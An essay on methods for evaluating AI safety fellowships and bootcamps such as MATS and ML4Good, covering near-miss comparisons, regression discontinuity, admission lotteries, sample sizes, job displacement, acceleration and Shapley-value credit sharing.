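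Applicants who declined a place or dropped out should stay in the accepted group. They may have left because they found a good job or because they lost interest, and the assessor can't identify the rejected applicants who would have done the same.

The method assumes that the two groups were equally promising. This is plausible if admission scores predict later performance only weakly, as they seem to in AI safety, because luck then mostly decides which of two applicants a point apart ranks higher. Any real difference between the groups will usually favour the people who got in, which makes the programme look better than it is. A large effect in a near-miss comparison is therefore weaker evidence for a programme than an effect close to zero is against it.

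The assessor needs the final scores, the decisions and the applicants' names, and can find most of the outcomes in public records. But applicants supplied their information for an admission decision, not for a study of their later careers. The auditor recommended that programmes either ask past applicants for consent or write a formal assessment of whether the programme has a legitimate interest in using the data. Asking for consent could skew the comparison if successful alumni agree and rejected applicants ignore the email, so the assessor should report how many in each group consented. For future cohorts, a tick box for consent on the application form would be enough. The analyst should see codes instead of names, and nobody should publish results about an individual.

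### Regression discontinuity

A single cohort has few applicants near the cutoff, and widening the group brings in people who are less alike. Regression discontinuity uses applicants further from the cutoff by estimating how outcomes change with the score. The assessor plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

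Suppose a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, and the assessor studies applicants who scored from 60 to 80. Of those accepted, 76% now work in AI safety, compared with 56% of those rejected. But within each group the share rises by one percentage point for every extra mark, and the accepted applicants scored ten marks higher on average. Ten of the 20 percentage points therefore reflect whom the programme selected. At a score of 70, the trend among those accepted gives 71% and the trend among those rejected gives 61%, so the programme's estimated effect is ten percentage points.

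This assumes that without the programme, outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. That would be false if staff had raised favourite applicants' scores from 69 to 70, or if another funder gave grants to everyone with 70 or more. The fitted lines also have to be roughly the right shape. Evaluators can check for existing differences by running the same analysis on something from before the programme, such as earlier publications. If these also jump at the cutoff, the applicants on either side of it already differed before the programme began.

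Unlike a near-miss comparison, the method needs a numerical score for everyone in the range and a record of every exception to the cutoff. It can still estimate the effect of a place when there are exceptions. If scoring at least 70 raises an applicant's chance of a place from 20% to 70%, and the share working in AI safety rises by 10 percentage points at the cutoff, the effect of a place is 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20 percentage points. MATS would be harder to study because its mentors choose the fellows, so there is no single cutoff and the assessor would need each mentor's ranking. Reviewers may also mean different things by the same score, which a programme can test by comparing two reviewers' scores for the same application.

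### Two studies of early-career science funding

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied these methods to a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The Matthew effect is the tendency for early success to bring further success. The funder ranks applicants and funds everyone above a strict cutoff, so the researchers could compare the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked applicants it turned away.

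The narrow winners were more likely than the near-misses to win a later mid-career grant from the same funder (26% against 10%). After eight years they had received about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%). But there was no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff, so the winners' work had not measurably improved. Having won once may have impressed later reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

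Near-misses were also less likely to apply for the mid-career grant (40% did, compared with 59% of narrow winners). Bol and colleagues found that this was not because they had left academia or the country. About a quarter of the near-misses who applied won the grant. If 59% had applied and won at that rate, about 15% of near-misses would have won instead of 10%, so their lower application rate explains roughly a third of the 16-point gap.

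Alumni of a fellowship may win more jobs and grants than near-misses, the applicants who narrowly missed a place, without being better researchers, so an assessor should measure their work as well as count jobs. Rejection can also change what people do. If it discourages some near-misses from working on AI safety, the comparison exaggerates how much the programme added to the field, because nobody would have rejected them if the programme had never existed.

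Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found what looks like the opposite. They compared junior scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won one. The Matthew effect predicts that the near-misses would do worse. More of them did disappear from the agency's system for good, and the setback predicted a more than 10% chance of doing so. But the near-misses who stayed went on to publish work with more impact than the narrow winners did. The researchers argued that failure had made them stronger.

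#### People who drop out

Near-misses who stayed in science could also outperform narrow winners because the weaker near-misses left. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near-misses, and each group has 50 strong scientists who will each produce 10 units of good work and 50 average ones who will each produce 4. All the winners stay in science and average 7 units. All 50 strong near-misses stay too, but 30 of the average ones leave. The remaining 70 near-misses average 8.3 units, more than the winners, even though rejection improved nobody's work. In total, the near-misses produce 580 units and the winners 700.

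Wang and colleagues corrected for this problem by removing the weakest winners until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near-misses were still ahead. In the imaginary example, removing 30 average winners would make the two groups equal, so their result suggests that dropout wasn't the only cause. However, the correction can fail if strong winners also leave for unrelated reasons, such as moving abroad, because removing weak winners doesn't replace the strong ones who left.

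Other researchers later repeated both studies with 109,624 applications to 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among early-career applicants, 26% of winners received later funding, compared with 15% of losers. Near the cutoff the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the overall gap came from differences between the applicants. As in the American study, near-misses who applied again after five years had been publishing more highly cited work than narrow winners who did the same. But this advantage disappeared when the researchers included people who never applied again, and it didn't appear over ten years. They concluded that failure probably hadn't improved anyone's work, and that rejected scientists were more likely to try again if they were already doing well.

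An assessor of an AI safety programme should follow everyone who applied and count those who left the field as contributing nothing to it. Comparing only the people who still work in AI safety could make a useful fellowship look harmful. If the fellowship keeps some average researchers in the field who would otherwise have left, it increases the total amount of research but lowers the average quality of the alumni being compared.

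### An admission lottery

A lottery makes the two groups alike by design. Staff accept the strongest applicants and reject the weakest as usual, then draw lots among the rest for the remaining places. A programme with 100 places might fill 70 directly and draw lots among 60 borderline applicants for the other 30. The assessor later compares all 30 lottery winners with all 30 losers, whether or not the winners attended.

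Choosing participants by lottery from among the good applicants requires fewer assumptions than the other methods. The two groups can differ only by chance before the programme starts, and the assessor doesn't have to guess how outcomes change with the application score. But a lottery needs more good applicants than places, an honest draw and a way of tracing the applicants who weren't picked, and somebody has to plan it before the application round begins.

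Economists have for years used a lottery to fill places at mentoring workshops. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020) evaluated these two-day workshops, at which senior women advised junior ones on research and careers. There were always more applicants than places. The organisers removed unsuitable applications, grouped the rest by research area and chose participants at random within each group, often accepting more people than they refused. They told everyone that the selection was random, which probably made rejection less discouraging.

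The researchers then traced 365 women from six workshops held between 2004 and 2014, mostly through CVs, university websites and publication databases, and lost track of only seven. A workshop place raised the chance of having a permanent academic post, or one that could become permanent, by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error from about zero to 22 points. Participants were also more likely to have tenure at a highly ranked department, but no more likely to have tenure overall. An organiser who chose the outcome after seeing these results could have reported either success or failure.

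The political science workshops copied this design and found almost no lasting effect. The researchers who ran them suggest that the economists' result may have been partly luck, since the economists matched applicants less closely before the draw. Another possible explanation is that two of the three political science workshops were online. It is unclear which explanation is right, but organisers can't assume that their mentoring programme works just because a similar one did.

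Of the 163 women who lost the economists' lottery and formed the control group, 42 applied again and 28 eventually attended. Removing those 28 would have biased the comparison, because people who try again are probably more determined than average. Ginther and colleagues instead kept everyone in their original group and divided the difference in success rates by the difference in attendance rates. For example, if all the winners and 20% of the losers eventually attend, and the winners' success rate is eight percentage points higher, the effect of attending is 8 ÷ 0.8, or ten points.

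Applicants rejected by one AI safety fellowship can join another. If all the applicants a fellowship narrowly rejected joined one that was just as good, comparing them with participants would show no effect. That result would correctly indicate that the first fellowship could close without loss, provided the other had spare places, but it would be badly misleading about whether fellowships in general are useful.

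### A conference study without a lottery

The closest example from the communities that AI safety programmes recruit from is a study of EAGxAustralia 2023, a conference for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Fodor and Tidmarsh, members of the organising committee, surveyed attendees before the conference and six months later. Their 2024 report compared how much attendees had changed with how much non-attendees had changed. The non-attendees came mostly from the movement's Australian mailing list and Facebook groups.

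Only 78 people completed both surveys, and about 42% of those who answered the first one didn't answer the second. Across 20 measures, including events attended, friends in the movement and job applications, the researchers found no convincing effect. Donations seemed to fall sharply among non-attendees, but this was probably due to the timing of the surveys. The survey asked about the previous six months, and some people give once a year, just before the Australian tax year ends in June.

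The two groups were very different at the start. Attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement and had been to 5.7 events in six months, while non-attendees had 4.9 friends and had been to 3.1 events. Comparing how much each group changed allows for these different starting points, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference. One attendee pointed out that some people at the conference already organised their lives around the movement and could hardly have become more involved.

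The sample was also too small. A commenter calculated that a study of this size had only a 22.8% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 on the survey's scales, and that it would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. A member of the team that supports the conferences welcomed the result but didn't expect it to change their strategy, because they think much of the value comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator. If one attendee in ten benefits like this, a sample of 38 attendees would include about four of them.

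Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested that larger conferences could identify about 60 borderline applicants and admit half at random. This would make the admitted and rejected groups comparable, but with 30 people in each, the comparison could detect only a very large effect.

### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and count an effect as detected if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

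n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group still in the field, and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Participants still in the field | Comparison group still in the field | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55% | about 88 |
| 75% | 65% | about 330 |
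| 75% | 70% | about 1,250 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it has to separate the effect of a place on the programme from the effect of the applicant's score. If scores are spread evenly around the cutoff and one slope fits both sides, it needs about four times as many, or roughly 350 in each group for the largest effect in the table.

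ARENA's cohorts have about 30 people. If the assessor used ten people on each side of the cutoff in each of its eight cohorts, each group would have 80 people, just short of the number needed to detect a 20-point effect. A smaller fellowship could take many years to reach that number. Most programmes would therefore have to pool their data, as the auditor proposed.

To pool data from several programmes properly, the assessor compares accepted and rejected applicants within each cohort and then averages the differences. Combining all the applicants first would mean comparing people who narrowly missed a very selective fellowship with people who narrowly got into an easy one. The programmes would also have to agree on an outcome and a follow-up date, and the assessor would have to check for people who applied to more than one.

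The main drawback of a pooled estimate is that it describes an average programme. If half the programmes raise people's chances by 20 percentage points and half have no effect, the average is 10 points, and a funder can't tell which half to support. Grouping similar programmes would help a little. Funders could still use a pooled result to judge whether fellowships as a group deserve more money, and each programme could use it as a reasonable starting estimate of its own effect.

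If a small study finds no significant effect, readers may wrongly conclude that the programme doesn't work. With 40 people in each group and success rates of 75% for participants and 65% for rejected applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +30 points, so the programme might be harmful, useless or excellent. An assessor should publish that range instead of just reporting that the difference was not significant. The political scientists also tested whether they could rule out effects large enough to matter, and they could for 33 of their 35 outcomes.

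### Whether the borderline matters

A near-miss comparison measures the effect on people who barely got in, but a programme may do most of its good through a few outstanding participants. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, wrote that a bootcamp of 15 is mostly for its best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. In this person's experience, applicants near the bottom of the accepted list never turned out to be among the best participants. Comparing the 15th and 16th candidates would then miss most of the bootcamp's value.

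The auditor replied that the best applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change more careers among borderline applicants. The result for borderline applicants is the most useful one for a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it is less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

The assessment can't ignore the top participants, even though the auditor is probably right about who would enter the field anyway. Suppose the best three of 15 do work ten times as valuable as the others do, and a near-miss comparison shows that a place raises the chance of a ten-year career in AI safety by 20 percentage points. For the other 12, that amounts to 24 years of ordinary work. If the programme only gets the best three started six months sooner, it adds the equivalent of another 15 years. If one of them would otherwise never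 have entered the field, it adds about 100. The assessor has to estimate the effect on these three separately, from interviews and career histories, and should say that this estimate is much less certain.

Participants could also be compared with strong applicants who turned down a place. In the home-care programme that Cain and colleagues studied, women who were accepted but never came earned only $213 less than the controls in 1988, so they were a closer match than the rejected applicants. The researchers still hesitated to recommend this comparison because they didn't know why the women had stayed away. If the comparison group included an applicant who declined MATS for a job at an AI safety organisation, MATS would look worse than it is.

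Some programmes have no fixed number of places. The same ML4Good rater said that a bootcamp may run for 15 people because only 15 met its standard, and would have taken 25 if 25 had. Regression discontinuity still works in that case, even though the cutoff is less arbitrary than the auditor assumed, because applicants just above and just below a fixed standard can be very similar. The rater expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates. A fixed standard rules out a lottery unless the programme is willing to reject people it considers good enough. ML4Good says it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

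### The debate over randomising admission

In the discussion of the audit, a commenter with experience in global health urged MATS to fill one round at random from among its best applicants. Ryan Kidd thought the drawbacks would be too great. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years, so he considers every cohort important. Mentors volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and want only the best. Kidd regards mentors as MATS's main clients and considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. MATS could lose some mentors by assigning them fellows they hadn't chosen.

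These objections are strong against randomising a whole cohort but much weaker against a lottery for borderline places. In the earlier example, 60 borderline applicants compete for 30 places. If the 30 whom staff would have chosen are 5% more productive than the other 30, a random draw loses the equivalent of less than one place out of 100. If they are 20% more productive, it loses the equivalent of three. Mentors could also name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise and let MATS draw between them, so no mentor would have to work with a fellow they didn't want.

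Some people thought a lottery would be unfair to applicants at a critical point in their careers, particularly if the best applicant could lose. Others replied that if the ranking is mostly noise, a lottery with published rules is no less fair than pretending to know who is better. One person suggested giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified. This would ease their disappointment but also help them find jobs, which would make the programme's effect look smaller.

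Kidd also doubted that the results would be worth waiting for. New organisations, senior appointments and important research typically appear 6 to 18 months after MATS, and the global health commenter thought measuring faster career progress might take three to five years. A lottery held in 2027 might not give a useful answer until 2029 or later. By then the programme, the job market and AI could be very different.

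In response, the auditor proposed starting with past cohorts, since a near-miss comparison needs no lottery and makes no demands on mentors. People who applied to MATS in 2023 have already had three years to find jobs or leave the field. The assessor could also test MATS's stated aim of accelerating careers by comparing how many months accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first AI safety job.

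The global health commenter supported this comparison but trusted it less than a trial. A programme could run the analysis privately, adjust a few definitions and release the results only if they were flattering. To prevent this, the programme could publicly register its definitions and methods and give the scores to an outside analyst before anyone looks up the applicants' careers. Most of the work would be matching names to public profiles, and AI can now do much of that. The main obstacles are therefore getting consent and persuading several programmes to share their data.

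## Filled jobs, earlier starts and shared credit

A near-miss comparison can show that a fellowship made people more likely to work in AI safety, but this does not always lead to more research, because they may displace others. According to the auditor of the 17 programmes, a placement makes the field bigger only if the alumnus would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Alumni surveys and near-miss comparisons address the first condition, but none of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second. The closest evidence the auditor found came from 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. This suggests that those employers would not have hired the same people anyway, but they might have hired others who were just as good.

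### How much research a programme adds

Before any adjustment for quality, the number of research years a programme adds to the field is

C × Y × (1 − d₁) + A × G × (1 − d₂)

C is the number of converts, and Y is the average number of years they work in the field. A is the number of people the programme accelerated, and G is the average number of years they gained. The displacement rates, d₁ for converts and d₂ for accelerated people, are the shares of this work that others would have done anyway.

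Suppose a fellowship for 100 people converts ten, who each work in the field for eight years, and brings 40 others into it six months early. That is 80 + 20 = 100 years of work before accounting for displacement. If the displacement rate is 60% for both groups, the fellowship adds only 40 years.

The two rates can differ because people can gain time in different ways. Someone who gets a job six months sooner may keep another candidate out of it for that time, but someone who starts on the date they would have anyway and is fully productive six months sooner displaces nobody. If all 40 people in the example gained time in the second way, d₂ would be zero and the total would be 32 + 20 = 52 years.

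Displacement is often partial. Say an alumnus holds a post for three years. Without this person, the post would have stayed empty for six months and then gone to someone 80% as productive, who would have done the equivalent of two years' work. The alumnus therefore adds one year of work, and the displacement rate is 67%.

This calculation assumes that the runner-up does no other safety work. But the runner-up may take another safety job and displace a third person, and so on. Suppose there are five jobs, held by people who produce 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 units of work a year, and each employer hires the best person available. If a new researcher who can produce 9 joins the field, the person who produces 6 drops out and the field gains 3 units. But the employer that hired the newcomer may have had a runner-up who was nearly as good, so anyone relying on its answer alone would put the gain close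 to zero.

Alumni who start organisations create jobs instead of filling them, so they usually displace fewer people. But they need money that funders might otherwise have given to another project.

### Asking employers who was next

Hiring managers know best who else could have done a job. The auditor suggested asking them, at the time of hiring, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The timing matters because a few years later a good hire will look like the only possible choice. The assessor should also ask how much longer the search would have taken and how productive the next person would probably have been.

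These answers are still guesses. Managers have usually seen the runner-up only in interviews or a short test, and they have a reason to praise their own choice. An assessor can partly correct for this by asking the same questions about people hired from outside any programme. If managers call nearly all of those people irreplaceable too, the same claim about a fellowship's alumni is weak evidence.

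Recruitment records depend less on opinion and show how long posts stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply. If junior research posts fill within a month and each has several acceptable finalists, displacement is probably high. If employers often give up without hiring anyone, an extra strong candidate may add almost a full researcher to the field.

To judge displacement, the assessor needs to know how many applicants the employer would have been willing to hire, and why any search failed. Displacement can be low even when a job attracts many applicants. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) reports anecdotal evidence that many openings for generalists, such as operations staff, attract hundreds of applicants but almost nobody the employer wants. Posts can also go unfilled for reasons other than a shortage of good people. In its late-2025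 interviews, MATS found that some larger organisations had room to grow but could not because of internal limits on staff numbers.

The auditor had seen no public test of whether the field is short of people or short of places for them, and was considering running one if employers would share their hiring data.

### Helping employers choose

A fellowship can be useful to employers even if every alumnus takes a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. The people MATS interviewed said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Hiring the wrong person can do serious harm to an organisation with few supervisors, and a fellowship lets a mentor watch someone work for months.

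An assessor can estimate this benefit by asking employers what they would have spent to find and test the same person. If a fellowship saves 40 hours of senior staff time on each of 25 hires, it saves 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. The fellowship may also help employers pick better people, but a lower displacement rate already accounts for that, so the assessor shouldn't count it again.

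If a fellowship is mainly useful for choosing people, there may be a cheaper way to do it. Some organisations suggested that MATS run four-week work trials purely to identify good candidates. These would produce less research but could test four to five times as many people. Others complained that even three months is often too short to tell whether someone can do research independently or only works well under close supervision.

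Some of the benefit to alumni also comes from displacing other candidates. Żurek thinks it is hard to become an attractive candidate without a research fellowship, yet fellowships mostly admit people with research skills. An employer may choose an alumnus over an able operations manager without a fellowship because it knows less about the manager.

### What the field is short of

The value of one more junior researcher depends on whether the field has room for them. MATS found a shortage of supervisors, which suggests that it often doesn't, at least in technical research. Even organisations with money look for people who can work almost independently from the start.

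Suppose 100 supervisors can each take three juniors. The 301st junior has to wait or take someone else's place, so a programme that produces one more junior adds almost nothing at first. A programme that turns a junior into a supervisor two years sooner opens three places for those two years. A programme that teaches juniors to need less help also opens places, because their supervisors can take on more people. An assessor who counts only how many alumni have jobs will miss the difference between these programmes.

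Employers told MATS that they mostly want people who can run experiments quickly within an established line of research. But they expected AI to reduce the need for junior technical staff within two to five years, and most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. According to the interviews, senior engineers also get more out of AI tools because they notice when code is badly designed. A fellowship that trains people only to carry out someone else's experiments could therefore place its alumni easily in 2026 and still add few years of useful work.

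The report's author, John Teichman of MATS, describes it as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It included fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. A reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report. MATS had not done so formally, but thought the broad types of researcher described in that report were still useful.

Żurek reviewed about three years of writing on hiring and training in AI safety and reached a similar conclusion, but covered more kinds of work. Żurek gave the same estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows for 2026, and added that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field has trouble finding senior researchers, research managers, experienced operations staff and grant-makers. A grant-maker whom Żurek cited estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants.

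This implies that one more junior researcher is worth much less than one more person who can do a job employers struggle to fill. Żurek still thinks new training programmes could do a lot of good if they recruit more senior people or fill particular gaps. A good head of operations, for example, might let an organisation hire several more researchers. Kairos and Constellation similarly argue that the shortage of competent generalists is among the field's largest, and that ambitious junior people take research fellowships even when research doesn't suit them. They were announcing a programme for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to emphasise that shortage. If they are right, a fellowship can do harm by turning a potential programme manager into an average researcher.

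Żurek's review relies heavily on the MATS interviews and on other writing by MATS and Ryan Kidd, so it does not independently confirm what the interviews found. Żurek acknowledges this, and says she had been involved in AI safety for only four months when she wrote it. The latest good estimate she found of the field's size was from 2023, so it is hard to compare the number of new graduates with the number of posts. The two sources make a reasonable case that displacement is high among junior technical researchers, but neither measures it.

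If an introductory course helps someone win a place at a fellowship that rejects 97% of applicants, another applicant, who may be almost as good, loses that place. A course that counts fellowship admissions as successes therefore has a displacement problem even before its graduates apply for jobs.

### The case for acceleration

Kidd argues that the main goal of MATS is acceleration, so critics who ask how many people it converted are looking for the wrong effect. MATS picks the strongest applicants, even though many might have entered the field anyway.

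Kidd set out the reasoning in January 2024, in the discussion of Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). Becoming a competent safety researcher takes a long time, and many people drop out. Aspiring researchers often need one of the field's few experienced mentors, because much of the relevant knowledge is hard to write down. MATS recommends that applicants first take an introductory course, so most of its fellows already know about the problem and need help to start contributing.

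Kidd added in 2026 that MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a leading safety organisation, so fellows would presumably go straight to such a job if they could. This is good evidence that MATS was the best option many of them had. But we can't infer from it how much time MATS saved them, or whether they would have found a job a month later without it.

The published figures on time saved are modest. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. If the first group gained nine months on average, the second gained three and a half, and everyone else gained nothing, the overall average is about 1.4 months, which is shorter than the programme itself. However, a publication date is a poor measure of how quickly someone becomes a good researcher, and the average leaves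 out work that would not exist without MATS.

Some individual effects may be much larger. Kidd quoted Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus, who thought its line of research would probably have begun anyway but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year. That speed-up could affect everyone who later works on the subject.

#### Data that would test it

To test Kidd's claim with the auditor's comparison of start dates, an assessor would compare the share of accepted applicants who were in the field at several dates with the share of near-misses who were. The figures in this table are invented.

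| Time since the admission decision | Accepted applicants in the field | Near-misses in the field | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 24 months | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 36 months | 75% | 75% | none |

If nobody was in the field at the start and the shares changed steadily between these dates, each place added an average of 0.3 years of work (a little under four months), or 30 years for every 100 places, before any correction for displacement. An assessor who looked only after 36 months would find no effect, while one who looked only after 12 months might conclude that the programme had converted 20 people in every 100, when it had converted nobody. If the difference had stayed at ten points, the programme would have converted about ten in every 100.

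Here too, the comparison must include people who never enter the field. Otherwise a programme that persuades hesitant people to keep trying for two years could appear to slow people down.

Fellowships can also delay careers. A MATS fellow who takes the full extension may spend more than a year in the programme, while an applicant who was narrowly rejected may have been in a permanent job for most of that time. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by Chris Clay found that more than 10% of fellows went on to do another fellowship, which did not seem very efficient to Clay. A second fellowship is worthwhile if it leads to a job the person could not otherwise have got, or makes them much better at the job they get, but otherwise it mostly delays their start.

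Job dates don't show whether someone learned faster, which is a large part of Kidd's argument. To assess that, the assessor could ask employers when each person could first run a project without close supervision, and compare alumni with near-misses who found similar jobs. But this comparison leaves out near-misses who never got a job, so it would tend to understate the fellowship's effect.

Acceleration becomes more valuable relative to conversion when research has little time left to help. Over ten years, a convert adds 20 times as much work as someone who starts six months early. If only the next three years matter and the convert spends the first of them learning, the convert adds two years of work, which is only four times as much. Kidd's forecast that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon therefore makes the emphasis on speed more reasonable, but evidence that MATS saves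 people time is still needed.

### Careers that pass through several programmes

Many researchers have attended more than one programme. The researcher who went from AI Safety Camp to MATS, for example, had also taken the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals. All three programmes could list this person as a success, and anyone who added up their reports would then count the same researcher three times.

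This appears to be common in Clay's data, where 139 of the people covered (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The share was 29.8% at ERA and 32.3% at the Talos Network, two of the fellowships Clay studied. These figures cover only fellowships that could lead directly to a job, so the overlap would be greater if they included introductory courses and bootcamps.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide the credit. The assessor imagines the contributors joining one at a time and notes how much each adds. A contributor's share is the average of what that contributor adds across every possible order of joining.

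Suppose a person went through a bootcamp and a fellowship, and their career is worth 10. If both programmes were necessary, the first in the imagined order adds nothing and the second adds 10. Each programme comes first in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over both gives each a share of 5. If either programme alone would have been enough, the first adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each share is again 5.

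| | Loss if the bootcamp had not run | Loss if the fellowship had not run | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both were necessary | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Either would have been enough | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first two columns of figures show the counterfactual effects. These add up to 20 in one case and zero in the other, although the career is worth 10 in both.

Most real careers fall between these extremes. Say a career would have been worth 10 with both programmes, 6 with only the fellowship, 2 with only the bootcamp and 0 without either. The bootcamp adds 2 on its own and 4 on top of the fellowship, so its share is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3. The fellowship adds 6 on its own and 8 on top of the bootcamp, so its share is (6 + 8) / 2 = 7.

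#### Sempere's argument

In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) argues that people should use these shares to judge impact. They always add up to the total, they give equal credit to contributors who play the same part, and nobody can get more credit by waiting to join last. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so neither had any counterfactual effect if the other would have invented it anyway. Sempere thinks it makes more sense to give each half the credit.

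Counterfactual credit can also lead donors to coordinate badly. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. The joint project needs both donors, so each has a counterfactual effect of 15. Donors who want the largest counterfactual effect may therefore choose it, although the separate projects would do 20 units of good in total. Each donor's Shapley share is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, which favours the better choice.

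Sempere also applies the method to hiring. In the example, a post is worth 100, and seven equally qualified applicants would otherwise be idle. Each applicant has a counterfactual effect of zero, because another could do the job. Sempere gives the employer a share of 85.71 and each applicant 2.38, but those are the figures for six applicants. With seven, the employer gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8. Either way, the employer gets most of the credit, which fits the evidence that the field does not lack junior researchers.

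#### Why decisions need the marginal effect

A funder deciding whether to pay for one more programme needs to know its marginal effect, or what would change as a result. In the example of the two donors, suppose the first has already given $1,000 to the joint project and can't take it back. The second donor can now add 15 units by completing the project or 10 by paying for something else. A commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that comparing the second donor's shares of credit, 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for the alternative, leads to the worse choice.

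*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes the same point with a case based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. Two people together save two lives. Neither would have saved anyone alone, and each would have acted regardless of the other. When deciding what to do, each should count both lives, because both would be lost if either person failed to act. The same reasoning applies to a fellowship that completes a career begun at a bootcamp, if the bootcamp will run regardless.

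The commenter proposed treating decisions others have already made as fixed and dividing credit only among people who are still deciding. If only one person is still deciding, their Shapley share equals their marginal effect. Someone else replied that funders usually decide again every year and respond to each other, so a funder that always waits for others to pay first may find that they stop paying.

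Shapley shares can also make a redundant programme look worthwhile. Suppose either the bootcamp or the fellowship alone would have been enough to produce a career worth 10. Each gets a share of 5 and costs the equivalent of 3, so both look worth running, but the funder could close one and still get the whole career. Each programme's counterfactual effect is zero, so a funder that used those figures instead might close both and lose the career. The funder can avoid both mistakes by comparing every combination. Running both gives 10 − 6 = 4, running one gives 10 − 3 = 7, and running neither gives 0.

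The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that persuade 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate bodies that were all necessary. A programme's share of the credit for a career would also shrink if the assessor counted the participant, the mentor and the employer as contributors.

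Kidd agreed that it is often hard to divide credit between programmes. He proposed judging each one by how well it handles its own stage, then giving more money to whichever stage most limits the number of people reaching the next. In his view, MATS and AI Safety Camp should both turn people who understand the problem into people who can do research and get hired or funded. Linda Linsefors of AI Safety Camp rejected the idea of fixed stages. Some people attend the camp more than once, and one person who led a project one year joined someone else's the next. A funder that followed Kidd's proposal could miss what the camp does for people who don't move through the field in the expected order.

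The camp's organisers instead asked Arb to find out from alumni how much each programme had contributed. An assessor could get more useful answers by asking what would probably have happened without the first programme, without the second, and without either. By comparing these estimates with the person's actual career, the assessor could calculate each programme's share of the credit and the effect of closing it, although the estimates have the same weaknesses as other alumni guesses.

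## Judging the quality of people and research years later

Counting research years gives every year equal weight, even though one alumnus may develop a test that several AI companies adopt and another may write papers nobody uses. An assessor therefore also has to judge quality, which has no agreed definition. MATS's organisers write in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* that defining good alignment research is very complicated and would need a post or two of its own.

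The measures become available at different times. Mentors' ratings arrive at the end of a fellowship, publications and first jobs usually within a year or two, and citations and new organisations over several years. Effects on how companies build AI or how governments regulate it can take longer still. The early measures are the easiest to collect, but they predict the later ones poorly.

### Mentors' ratings

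A mentor who meets a fellow every week sees how they deal with failed experiments and confusing results, which an outsider can't learn from the final paper. The most detailed public evidence on what mentors' ratings are worth is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May, which includes the 2025 alumni survey figures discussed earlier. It is unsigned, but the writer probably worked for MATS, because they had access to its applications, ratings and surveys and make recommendations for its next cohort. We can't assume that MATS endorses the conclusions. A remark about saving a data fault "to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did some of the work.

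MATS mentors score fellows on skill in their subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in these scores, depending on the cohort. If the four scores were unrelated, that figure would be little more than 25%. The analysis attributes this to the halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow affects every score. Good researchers may also be good at several things. Either way, the four scores contain little more information than one overall mark, and a high score for commitment is weak evidence that a fellow will stay in AI safety.

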